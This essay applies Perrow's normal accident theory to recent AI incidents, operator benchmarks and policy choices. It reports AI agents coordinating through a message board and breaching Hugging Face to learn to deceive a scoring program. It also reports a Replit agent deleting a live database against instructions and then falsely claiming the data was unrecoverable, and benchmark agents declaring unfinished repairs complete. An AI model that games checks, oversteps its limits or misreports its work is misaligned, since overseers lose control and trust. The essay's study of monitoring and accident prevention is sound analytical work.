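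A related explanation is that, without anyone being reckless, a practice that breaks a safety norm can gradually come to seem acceptable because nothing bad follows. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this idea from the *Challenger* disaster, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. By 27 June agents had been leaving each other messages for six weeks without visible harm, which may have made it easier for staff to let the test continue. But this is a guess about their thinking, and OpenAI has published little that would confirm it.

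These explanations conflict less than their titles suggest. Horatau explains why the agents could communicate, and Nguyen and colleagues explain why nobody stopped them. Only FAI's essay implies that better management could not have prevented the accident, and the answers to the four questions give that claim little support.

Several failures interacted, and nobody seems to have foreseen that hundreds of agents would cooperate. Their purpose was also hard to predict. According to Forlini, investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers to their tasks and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive the scoring program. OpenAI's version of that program did not include the check the agents were guarding against, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

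But the behavior was comprehensible. In June the responders correctly worked out that agents were using the service to communicate and to move through the network. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, OpenAI was mostly not watching. It had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitors since then, knowing what to look for.

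There was also plenty of slack, since OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point and lost only some research time. The agents breached Hugging Face about three days after resuming their messages, and OpenAI took about twelve days to find out. The ratio of the first time to the second is 0.25, close to the 0.3 for Three Mile Island's steam generators, but here it was low because detection was slow, not because the harm came fast.

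OpenAI's safety effort was mixed. It had built the isolated environment, and responders investigated each alert. But it left its best monitoring off some of its most dangerous tests, and it restarted them without its leaders knowing about the message board. OpenAI concedes weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because the effort was mixed, the incident was not a normal accident under Perrow's later definition. As at Three Mile Island, though, an early warning had not reached the people who needed it.

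### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, so its incidents come from ordinary use rather than tests. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and it wrote in a blog post a few days later that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed, and so many sent requests at once that the responses were delayed. Cars stood in the road and added to the congestion until Waymo suspended the service.

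This can happen suddenly. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote workers, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once every two hours, or about eight requests a minute in total, so hardly any car has to wait. During a power cut, each car asks after every ten minutes of driving. The workers can then keep only 40 × 10 = 400 cars moving, while the other 600 stand still.

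Each car's request was a sensible precaution on its own, like the pauses that trading firms had programmed before the flash crash. The harm came from many cars relying on the same few people at once. Of the incidents discussed here, this one comes closest to a normal accident, although the harm was small and Waymo could explain it within days. A strict judge might still say that a taxi company should have planned for a large power cut.

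*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. Several cars made the same mistake, which suggests a common-mode failure. But road works are an ordinary hazard, and nothing in the report suggests that separate faults had to combine.

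The same article reports that in more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, but unlike most evidence about AI accidents, it counts the miles driven without incident. It is good evidence that a system can rely on neural networks, act faster than a person could intervene, and still be safer than the people it replaces.

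The record is weaker evidence about accidents that involve many cars at once. An injury crash usually involves one Waymo car, so each mile tests how well the cars avoid such crashes. A weakness that all the cars share may appear only when something unusual affects them together, such as a citywide power cut or a faulty software update. Only a handful of such events may have occurred in 270 million miles. The crash rate may also leave out the harm they cause. The San Francisco stall blocked streets during an emergency, but it would not change the crash rate if nobody was hurt in a collision.

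### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He wrote on X that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

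Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate the databases that applications use from those that developers experiment on, as software teams elsewhere had done for decades. The deletion was a component failure, since anyone could have foreseen that a program able to delete a live database might do so. The agent's false report is more worrying. Lemkin had slack because the data could be recovered, but that would not have helped him if he had believed the agent. The light for the relief valve at Three Mile Island misled the operators in much the same way.

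### The verdicts

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Waymo in the power cut | Waymo on freeways | Replit's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did several failures interact? | Yes | Mainly working parts interacted | Apparently not | Barely. A false report followed the deletion |
| Was it unforeseen, and incomprehensible at the time? | Unforeseen in scale, but responders partly understood it in June | Unforeseen in scale, but soon understood | No | No |
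| Was there too little slack? | No. OpenAI could have stopped the tests | Yes, among the remote workers | No. Waymo could suspend freeway rides | No. The data was recoverable |
| Had the organization made a serious effort at safety? | Mixed | Apparently yes | Unclear | No |
| Was it a normal accident? | No, on the strict definition | Close to one, with little harm | No | No |

### What incident reports leave out

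Four incidents cannot show how often AI systems have normal accidents, and more incidents would not help, because hardly anyone counts the uses in which nothing went wrong. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of reports in the public AI Incident Database, notes that wider use has brought a surge in incidents and suggests that current methods of prevention may be falling short. The surge alone does not show that they are, because incidents can increase while the rate per use falls. If reports rise from 10 to 40 a year while uses rise from 1 million to 10 million, reports per million uses fall from 10 to 4. The OpenAI tests are a partial exception because the total number of agents is roughly known. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* puts it at tens of thousands, so the 1,200 on the message board were probably a few percent of the total.

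The number of reports also depends on what companies look for and choose to reveal. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest cases critical but had not discovered or disclosed them for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A chart of these cases by date of disclosure would show accidents rising sharply after July, though much of the increase came from companies looking harder and disclosing more. An OpenAI employee told TIME that "related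 incidents have been happening for a while" (cited by the think tank CNAS, 2026).

Reporting laws fill only part of the gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the European duty to report AI incidents has important limits. As one example of the danger of underreporting, it cites a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. According to the magazine Information Age, an OpenAI agent was responsible, and the government did not learn of the breach until September.

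Companies can also influence which questions an investigation answers. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They covered events from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the first observation in May and the week in which OpenAI failed to notice the intrusion. Nguyen and colleagues add that the investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own inquiry had worked. The fourth question depends on these matters, so its answer rests largely on OpenAI's description of its own conduct. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating, and may obtain internal documents that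 show who knew what.

Incident databases usually contain even less detail. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the case, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July and has a summary written by AI. The entry attributes the intrusion to a malfunction and classifies it as disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI published its account of the missed warnings five weeks later. A researcher who relied on early entries like this one would probably classify the incident as a purely technical failure.

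Barkett and colleagues recommend two institutions borrowed from aviation, an independent investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board and an anonymous reporting system that does not assign blame. Anonymous reports might have told people outside the team about the May observation. They would not supply the missing count of uneventful uses, because companies would have to publish how many tasks their agents carry out, as Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive.

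## Whether AI operators could understand what human operators cannot

In the incidents so far, AI was the part that failed. Companies have also begun to use AI agents as operators that watch a system, look for the cause of a fault and repair it. Perrow assumed that the people running a complex system cannot always work out its state in the time they have. If AI operators can, some of the accidents he considered inevitable would be preventable.

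### What limits an operator

An operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, predict what a remedy would do, and act before the harm spreads. An AI agent can read far more than a person and respond sooner, but this helps only where speed or memory was the obstacle, and the operators in the accidents described in earlier sections faced other obstacles too.

| Task | Where speed or memory would have helped | Where it would not |
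|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Knight Capital's staff did not read 97 error messages | The relief valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the signal sent to the valve |
| Diagnosing | The nuclear regulator had a memo describing much the same sequence, but it also received some 2,000 event reports a year | No instrument measured how much water the core held |
| Predicting | OpenAI's leaders restarted the tests without knowing about the message board that staff had seen in May | Amazon had no recovery procedure for so many servers reconnecting at once |
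| Acting in time | Knight lost about $10 million a minute while technicians searched for the fault | The Ethiopian crew could not move the stabilizer by hand at high speed |

If two states of a system produce exactly the same readings, no operator can tell them apart by reasoning alone. If one state is nine times as common as the other, the best guess is always the common one, which is right 90 percent of the time but wrong whenever the rare state occurs. To do better, an operator needs another instrument or a safe way to test the system. Restarting one server out of hundreds does little harm and may reveal the cause of a fault. A reactor crew can run fewer harmless experiments, so AI operators should have a larger advantage in software than in a power plant.

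An AI operator might also ease Perrow's dilemma about combining central control with local decisions in an emergency. One agent could read every instrument and adjust any part of the plant within seconds. But every part would then depend on that agent, creating a new common-mode connection.

### How well agents diagnose software faults

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, in which researchers break a copy of a software service and ask an AI agent to find or repair the fault. Scores have risen quickly. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4 percent of the reliability problems they were given. A year later, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 faults in running services. The best diagnosis rate was 73 percent, and the best repair rate, achieved by a different agent, was 79 percent. One agent repaired 83 percent of 34 problems taken from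 ITBench and another early benchmark, AIOpsLab.

Some of these successes required little understanding. Clark and colleagues note that repeatedly restarting components would clear the alert in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. In their own tests, agents that had misdiagnosed a fault still repaired it in 22 to 62 percent of cases, sometimes by recognizing a symptom and applying its usual remedy. Such repairs are useful to a company whose website is down, but they are weak evidence that the agent understood the system. Scores can be lower when the task is only to find the cause. In May, leading models scored below 50 percent on Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026).

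A correct diagnosis can also be a lucky guess. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a finding from OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to the OpenRCA benchmark, that many correct answers did not rest on evidence the agent had gathered.

Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tried to separate errors caused by poor reasoning from those caused by missing information. They used the original OpenRCA, which provides recorded measurements from half an hour of trouble and asks for the faulty component, the type of fault and the time it began. GPT-5.2 got 130 of these details wrong across 70 cases. A second agent, which knew the right answers, then searched the data for evidence that would have led to them, and found it for 120 of the 130 errors.

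This suggests that better reasoning could correct most mistakes on this benchmark, but the audit, like an accident investigation, had the benefit of hindsight. Gopal and Krishnan therefore treat the other 10 errors as the minimum number caused by missing information. Two engineers who checked a sample mostly agreed with the audit, but they too had seen the answers.

The study also shows that the model's success depends heavily on knowing how to read the data. The researchers used the audit to write rules for recognizing each type of fault in one installation, then tried the rules on another. With the same measurements, the share of cases the model solved completely rose from 14 to 36 percent. In a separate test without those rules, deleting an instruction to favor the earliest abnormal reading raised the share from 14 to 24 percent. The instruction was sensible but misled the model, much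 as the rule never to let the pressurizer fill misled the human operators at Three Mile Island.

### Repairs that do not last

To repair a fault, an agent must predict what its actions will do. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 3,000 runs across 20 tasks, using recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. After the agent finished, the test kept sending traffic to the service and checked whether the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger. It also checked that the agent had not damaged data or changed settings outside its task. The best configuration passed 64.3 percent of the time, and the pass rate across all runs was 35 percent.

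Agents rarely failed because they were too slow. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, out of an hour allowed. Of the 1,638 runs in which they carried out every step of the reference solution, 41 percent still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog remained. In most of the others, the agent failed a safety check, often because it made a further change that undid its own repair. When the models were set to reason for longer, the pass rate rose only from 39 to 44 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

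Fu and colleagues also cite a benchmark that compared human administrators with automated systems at repairing databases. The humans repaired 93.4 percent of the faults safely, while the best automated system repaired 17.9 percent. At least in this kind of work, experienced people were still far ahead in mid-2026.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI in network and computer operations published up to August. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and suggest causes, but much less complete evidence for agents that make changes. Field data are also scarce. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) identifies only one published before-and-after study of AI that covers all four classic measures of software delivery. In that study, the average time to recover from a failure fell from 4.2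 to 2.8 hours, but the study followed one team through 42 changes, far too few to reveal anything about rare disasters.

### When faults interact

Perrow's premise is about failures that combine, so agents' performance on those failures matters more than their average score. Clark and colleagues included metastable failures, in which a brief disturbance leaves a service stuck even after the disturbance ends. In one problem, programs waited only 50 milliseconds for a reply before retrying, up to 30 times. This caused no trouble until a brief shortage of processing power delayed the replies. Every program then retried at once, and the retries kept the service overloaded. Amazon's servers got stuck in a similar way in October 2025, after the database had recovered.

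The agents usually found the bad retry settings, but none identified both of the interacting causes in any metastable problem. In one run, an agent found the shortage of resources and then dismissed the retries as a side effect. Agents also failed to diagnose an intermittent disk fault, which they attributed to the application. None proposed examining the disk, although they could have done so with standard commands.

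Agents did worse on the 13 problems with new types of failure than on those from older benchmarks. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both diagnosed and repaired 58 percent of the older problems but 15 percent of the new ones. Anthropic's Claude Code did so for 61 percent of the older problems and 28 percent of the new ones. But when the researchers added unrelated minor disturbances to make the tests more realistic, Claude Code scored 52 percent on the older problems and 49 percent on the new ones. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 13 new problems.

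These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may connect causes better, though later tests by Fu and colleagues give some reason for doubt. On tasks with several faults, agents often carried out only part of the solution, and in 549 of 595 such runs they declared the work complete. An operator that stops at the first plausible explanation will miss the combinations of faults that Perrow worried about, though it will handle single faults well.

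Faults can also overlap without causing one another. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced about 60 faults into a running service over an hour, so that roughly six were active at a time. No agent repaired more than 2.4 percent of them before they ended, and a simple program with fixed rules did equally well. With one agent, users experienced 50 percent more disruption than if nobody had intervened. The test was severe, because each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, the agents worked in bursts of under two minutes, and the researchers used cheaper models. But part of the difficulty would remain for any operator, because between 39 and 76 percent of the alerts, depending on the service, could have come from more than one active fault.

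So far, AI operators weaken Perrow's premise mainly in noticing trouble and diagnosing single faults. There is little evidence that they understand interacting failures better than people do, and hardly any of these studies tested people on the same problems.

### The operator as another part of the system

Even a very capable operator is another part of the system that can fail. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, responds to a proposal by the software entrepreneur Boris Tane that agents should answer every alert first and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but also expects that one day an agent will try to repair a fault it cannot handle and make it worse. The people who join later must then understand the original fault, everything the agent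 has changed, and what it may do next. They might even have to fight the agent while it keeps trying to make repairs.

Aviation has already had accidents of this kind with simpler automation. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), the safety researcher David Woods summarizes a reanalysis of 18 incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes hid each other's faults or counteracted the crew. Some compensated for a problem until the airplane was in an unusual state, then handed over control late. Links between the systems could also turn equipment duplicated for safety into a single point of failure. The reanalysis covered only flights that had gone wrong, so it does not show how many accidents automation prevents.

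The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of handing over control in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to a person. Operators then spend most of their time watching, which people can't do well for long, and they lose the skills they will need when the automation fails. Because they aren't running the plant themselves, they also lack a sense of how it has behaved recently. As the automation improves, operators get less practice and the cases left to them get harder.

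Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, applies similar reasoning to AI assistants, using a plausible but hypothetical example. Experienced engineers learn to check an assistant's diagnoses against their own knowledge of the system, but newcomers who have always had the assistant never build up that knowledge. Managers see faster repairs and expect more of them, but do not allow time for checking. Eventually the assistant confidently suggests a common fault when the real one is rare, and the company blames the engineer who believed it.

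Some of these dangers have practical remedies. One agent in the tests by Clark and colleagues could undo a failed repair and try another, and it had the highest repair rate when it used the stronger of its two models and there were no distractions. A company could require an agent to reverse its changes and call a person after two failed attempts, and give staff a switch that stops it. These measures would not help with actions that nobody can undo. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impossible. Software teams could handle some incidents without the agent, though repairs would be slower. A company should avoid running its AI operator on the same model as the agents it supervises, since they may miss the same problems.

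Human operators also make incidents worse. The crew at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling water, and Knight's technicians spread the faulty program to seven more servers. Hochstein's scenario is therefore a reason to compare human and AI operators, but it does not by itself justify keeping people in charge.

Routine performance alone is not enough to compare AI operators with human ones. Suppose a service has ten outages a year, each lasting ten minutes, and an AI operator prevents half of them, reducing downtime by 50 minutes a year. If the operator also adds a 2 percent annual chance of a three-day (4,320-minute) outage, expected downtime rises by 0.02 × 4,320, or about 86 minutes a year. The service would be down longer on average, but in most years its managers would see only the improvement.

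### A trial of rare, severe failures

A convincing trial would randomly assign several hundred software services to two groups. In one, people would respond to incidents with their existing tools. In the other, an AI agent would respond first, with permission to make repairs and call for help. The trial should assign whole services and their staff, rather than single incidents, because staff lose practice gradually and agents may leave defects that surface only later. In a computer simulation, Alenezi found that agents shortened recovery by 29 to 38 percent but could let more defects through by making failing tests pass without fixing the underlying fault.

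Before the trial, the organizers would define what counts as a severe failure, such as an essential function being down for more than eight hours or a permanent loss of customers' data. People who did not know which group a service was in would classify each failure.

The number of services depends on how rare severe failures are. Let a be the yearly failure rate per service without AI and b the rate with it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about 7.85 × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)² service-years, where one service-year is one service observed for a year. If AI operators halve the rate, the formula gives these figures:

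| Failures per service without AI | Service-years needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Ten a year | 5 |
| One in ten years | 471 |
| One in a hundred years | 4,710 |

A company could therefore confirm a benefit for routine failures within months and still know almost nothing about severe ones. The formula also assumes that services fail independently. If every agent ran on one model, a single fault could disable the whole AI group on the same day, so the trial would need several models and an analysis that accounted for clustered failures.

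Surprise drills could provide earlier evidence. Outsiders would plant two or more interacting faults in copies of the services, without telling the staff or the agents' developers what the faults were. In some drills, they would let the agent work for 20 minutes, then switch it off and leave the staff to deal with whatever it had done. If staff in the AI group took longer to restore the services than staff who had never had an agent, that would support Hochstein's fear. Repeating the drills each year, including some with no agent from the start, would show whether people were losing their skills as Bainbridge predicted.

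If routine failures became less frequent but severe ones did not, Perrow's premise would still hold for the accidents he cared about. If both became less frequent, and agents also handled the planted combinations better than people did, the premise would no longer hold for software services of that kind. It could still hold for a chemical plant or a reactor, where instruments may not measure what the operator needs to know and a wrong guess can do permanent damage.

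## Whether the argument justifies slowing or abandoning some uses of AI

Better operators, human or AI, can make accidents rarer, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Perrow ends his book with a rule for that decision, which compares the harm a technology could do with what society would lose without it.

### Perrow's rule

Perrow drew a second chart with two new axes. Net catastrophic potential covers the harm from both system accidents and component failure accidents. The cost of alternatives is what society would pay to get the same benefits in another way. *Book Review* describes the three groups into which he divided the chart:

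| Group | Position on the chart | Perrow's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential for catastrophe, cheap alternatives | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power |
| Restrict | Somewhat less risky, or harder to replace | Some shipping, genetic engineering research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low risk, costly alternatives, or both | Air traffic control, chemical plants, mining, highways |

He admitted that these placements were impressionistic. He left out harm to operators and gave most weight to bystanders and future generations, who neither run a system nor choose to use it. In *Accidents, Normal* he had in mind systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land. He wrote that society should abandon some of these, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be more linear and loosely coupled.

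Neither axis measures how likely an accident is. In his 1984 review *Beyond Body Counts*, the Harvard policy scholar Steven Kelman observed that Perrow and defenders of nuclear power disagreed mainly about the probability of a meltdown, not its severity. Kelman wondered how far experience and engineering could make surprising interactions rarer. Perrow thought the industry had too little experience to tell. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the industry's reactors had run for a combined 500 years, but those of Three Mile Island's size had run for fewer than 35. Even 35 combined years without a serious accident could not rule out a chance as high as 8 percent per reactor per year.

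Perrow later softened his verdict on nuclear power. At 81 he told IEEE Spectrum that plants could be safer than he had thought, and that he had become more afraid of the alternative, global warming. His original analysis had excluded pollution from fossil fuels because it is spread out and does not come from accidents. Once he counted it, the alternative to nuclear power looked much more harmful. A verdict under his rule can therefore change even if the technology stays much the same.

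### Five uses of AI

Applying the rule to AI means asking whom the worst credible accident would harm and how badly, whether complexity and tight coupling make it hard to prevent, and what the same work would cost without AI. Society may need a power grid, but the grid can run without an AI controller. The placements below are judgments, as Perrow's were.

| Use | Worst credible accident | Cost of doing without AI | Group |
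|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command, if AI decides on a launch | Nuclear war | Low for most countries, because people already decide | Abandon |
| Military targeting | Hundreds of deaths in one strike, or one error repeated at many sites | Moderate. Target selection is slower | Restrict |
| Automated AI research | Disputed, but possibly a powerful model that nobody can control | Disputed. Progress is slower, and rivals may continue | Restrict |
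| Direct control of a power grid | A long blackout across a region | Moderate. Existing controls work | Restrict |
| Office coding assistants | Usually lost work or a faulty program | High, because many people save time every day | Tolerate and improve |

### Nuclear command

Perrow classed military early warning as complex and tightly coupled. Excerpts from his book in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* describe a false alarm caused by a 46-cent computer chip. A device tested its connections to American command posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. The chip failed and changed the zero to a 2. Staff knew the alarm was false because satellites and radar showed no missiles, but they could not find the cause. Three days later the same alarm recurred, and air crews started their engines. Staff established in less than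 three minutes that it was false. As with the relief valve at Three Mile Island, headquarters knew what it had told its equipment to send but had no screen showing what the equipment actually sent.

People could dismiss the warning because they had independent evidence and enough time to look at it. If one AI model combined the satellite, radar and computer data into a single recommendation, an error in the model could affect all of that evidence at once.

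Some automation would still help. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argued that automation can process warnings faster, carry orders more reliably and give leaders more time in a crisis. It can also make a warning system harder to understand, and people may defer to it under pressure. The paper judged machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. Models have improved a lot since then, but no government can observe enough real nuclear crises to measure how often a model would fail in one.

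The case for keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions is strong because most countries would lose little by doing so. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A government sees more to lose if it fears that a first strike would destroy its weapons before its leaders could respond. Horowitz and colleagues expect such governments to be the most willing to accept risky automation.

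### Military targeting and the Minab school strike

The American company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the system helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran. The total reached 13,000 within a month.

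One of the first day's strikes, on 28 February 2026, hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports a UN mission's finding that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people at the school, 123 of them children. The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late November, so most of what is known about Maven's role in the strike comes from Bloomberg's interviews with people involved in that inquiry.

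| Statement | Basis for it |
|---|---|
| An American airstrike hit the school | The UN mission's finding. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World reported on its new procedures |
| Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Bloomberg's sources |
| Maven recommended the site for attack, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much | Bloomberg's sources |
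| Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site | Bloomberg's sources |
| A person made the final decision | The belief of the retired general David Petraeus. Bloomberg also described a human decision process |
| Maven's software was at fault | Unresolved. Palantir says there is no evidence of this |

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) includes Palantir's denial. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

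*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) retells Bloomberg's account of the records. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Years before the attack, satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed the change, but nobody had entered it in the main database used for targeting.

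If this account is right, the strike was not a normal accident, although several failures contributed to it. Anyone could foresee that an old record might lead to an attack on the wrong building, and the analysts had the information to prevent it. The military also had slack, because a school does not move. Perrow's rule still applies, because net catastrophic potential includes component failures.

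Maven reportedly cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems largely worked as programmed, and that people may be unable to keep up. But careful checking need not be very expensive. If checking one site against recent images took half an hour (an invented figure), checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Trained specialists may be scarce, but a military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably afford such a team.

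The benefit of speed is also uncertain. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victury". If faster strikes do not bring a war closer to its end, slower targeting is less of a disadvantage than it seems. The evidence therefore more clearly supports restricting the use of AI in targeting, with a required check for each site, than giving up software that organizes intelligence.

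US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An AI check could catch an outdated record if it examines new images, but it will probably repeat the error if it reads the same database as Maven.

### AI research, power grids and coding

In automated AI research, agents write programs, run experiments and help to train the next model. A fault in one model could affect how it builds and tests its successor, and the tests might then miss the fault. The process still has some slack, because a company can postpone a training run for weeks without directly endangering anyone. That slack shrinks if each new model immediately starts work on the next.

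Genetic engineering is the closest case in Perrow's book. The microbiologist Robert Pollack worried that a hybrid organism might survive in people and infect them. In February 1975, biologists held an international conference on the danger at Asilomar, California, and agreed to continue most of the work under containment rules. Perrow put this research in the group to restrict, although it had caused no catastrophe. Automated AI research fits there for a similar reason, since nobody can yet set a convincing upper limit on the harm. But Perrow's rule does not settle disagreements about how severe that harm could be. Someone who thinks such research could end in human extinction would place it with nuclear weapons, while someone who expects only faulty software would tolerate it.

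Perrow considered power grids tightly coupled but linear. AI controllers could make a grid more complex, especially if controllers in neighboring regions reacted to one another. Grid operators already have conventional software and trained staff, so they can use AI to predict demand without letting it switch lines on and off. If a forecast is poor, staff still have some time to find spare capacity.

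Office coding assistants belong at the other end of the chart. Staff can usually test the code and restore the earlier version, and a failure seldom harms bystanders. But the placement depends on where the code runs. If an assistant writes an update for security software on millions of computers, an error could cause harm comparable to the CrowdStrike outage.

### Remedies besides abandonment

Normal accident theory supports at least four remedies, which address different parts of the problem. A government or company can abandon a use of AI, add slack, simplify the system, or introduce changes slowly enough to find one fault before the next appears.

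The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to abandoning some uses of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI that far exceeds human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

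Perrow's rule supports the narrower ban better than a general pause. A pause on all advanced development would also delay low-risk uses, which have different alternatives and could harm different people. The best argument for the wider bill is that a general model can serve many purposes, so a government may find it easier to stop a few companies from building one than to police millions of users. This argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

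The talks on AI between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 concern slack. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

Human involvement adds slack only if the person has time to check the recommendation and has some evidence that did not come from the same system. If Petraeus is right, a person made the final decision at Minab, so the strike would have satisfied the agreement as Bessent described it. A more useful agreement would set a minimum time for review and require a second source of evidence for each target. A firm promise of human control over nuclear launches would go further, because it would mean giving up a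 use of AI.

Anthropic has slowed some of its AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the main early stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

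The theory supports slowing down because slower change gives faults less chance to combine. Suppose a company changes its agents once a week, each change contains a hidden fault, and staff take four weeks to find each one. About four undiscovered faults are then present at any time, and they can form six pairs. If the company makes one change every four weeks, only about one such fault is present, so it usually has no other fault to combine with. The benefit disappears if the company saves up its changes and releases them together.

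The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's ‘We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2’*, 2026). The delay therefore gives the world very little extra time, but it could still reduce accidents at Anthropic if staff use the six weeks to find and correct faults. The 14-day wait fits Perrow's theory better, because it adds slack between one model and the next. If serious faults took 30 days to appear on average, with the same chance each day, a little over a third would appear during the wait.

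None of these three measures makes a system simpler. OpenAI simplified its system on a small scale after the July 2026 incident by removing the service its agents had used to exchange messages. Grid operators could similarly give each region its own controller and allow only a few fixed signals to pass between controllers.

### "Abandoning AI is not an option"

Bianchi and colleagues accept Perrow's diagnosis but argue that "Abandoning AI is not an option" because hopes for a better future usually depend on improved AI, and because the technology is already too entangled with future economic development. They recommend looser coupling, regulation, and models that people can explain.

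This is a good reply to anyone who wants to give up AI altogether. In Perrow's terms, they are arguing that the alternatives cost too much. But a single use may be easy to give up even if the whole technology is not. A country can let hospitals use AI to read scans while keeping it away from nuclear launches. Their claim that AI is too entangled to stop also needs evidence for each use, since few people depend on a use that is new or still in testing.

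### The Morris worm and learning from accidents

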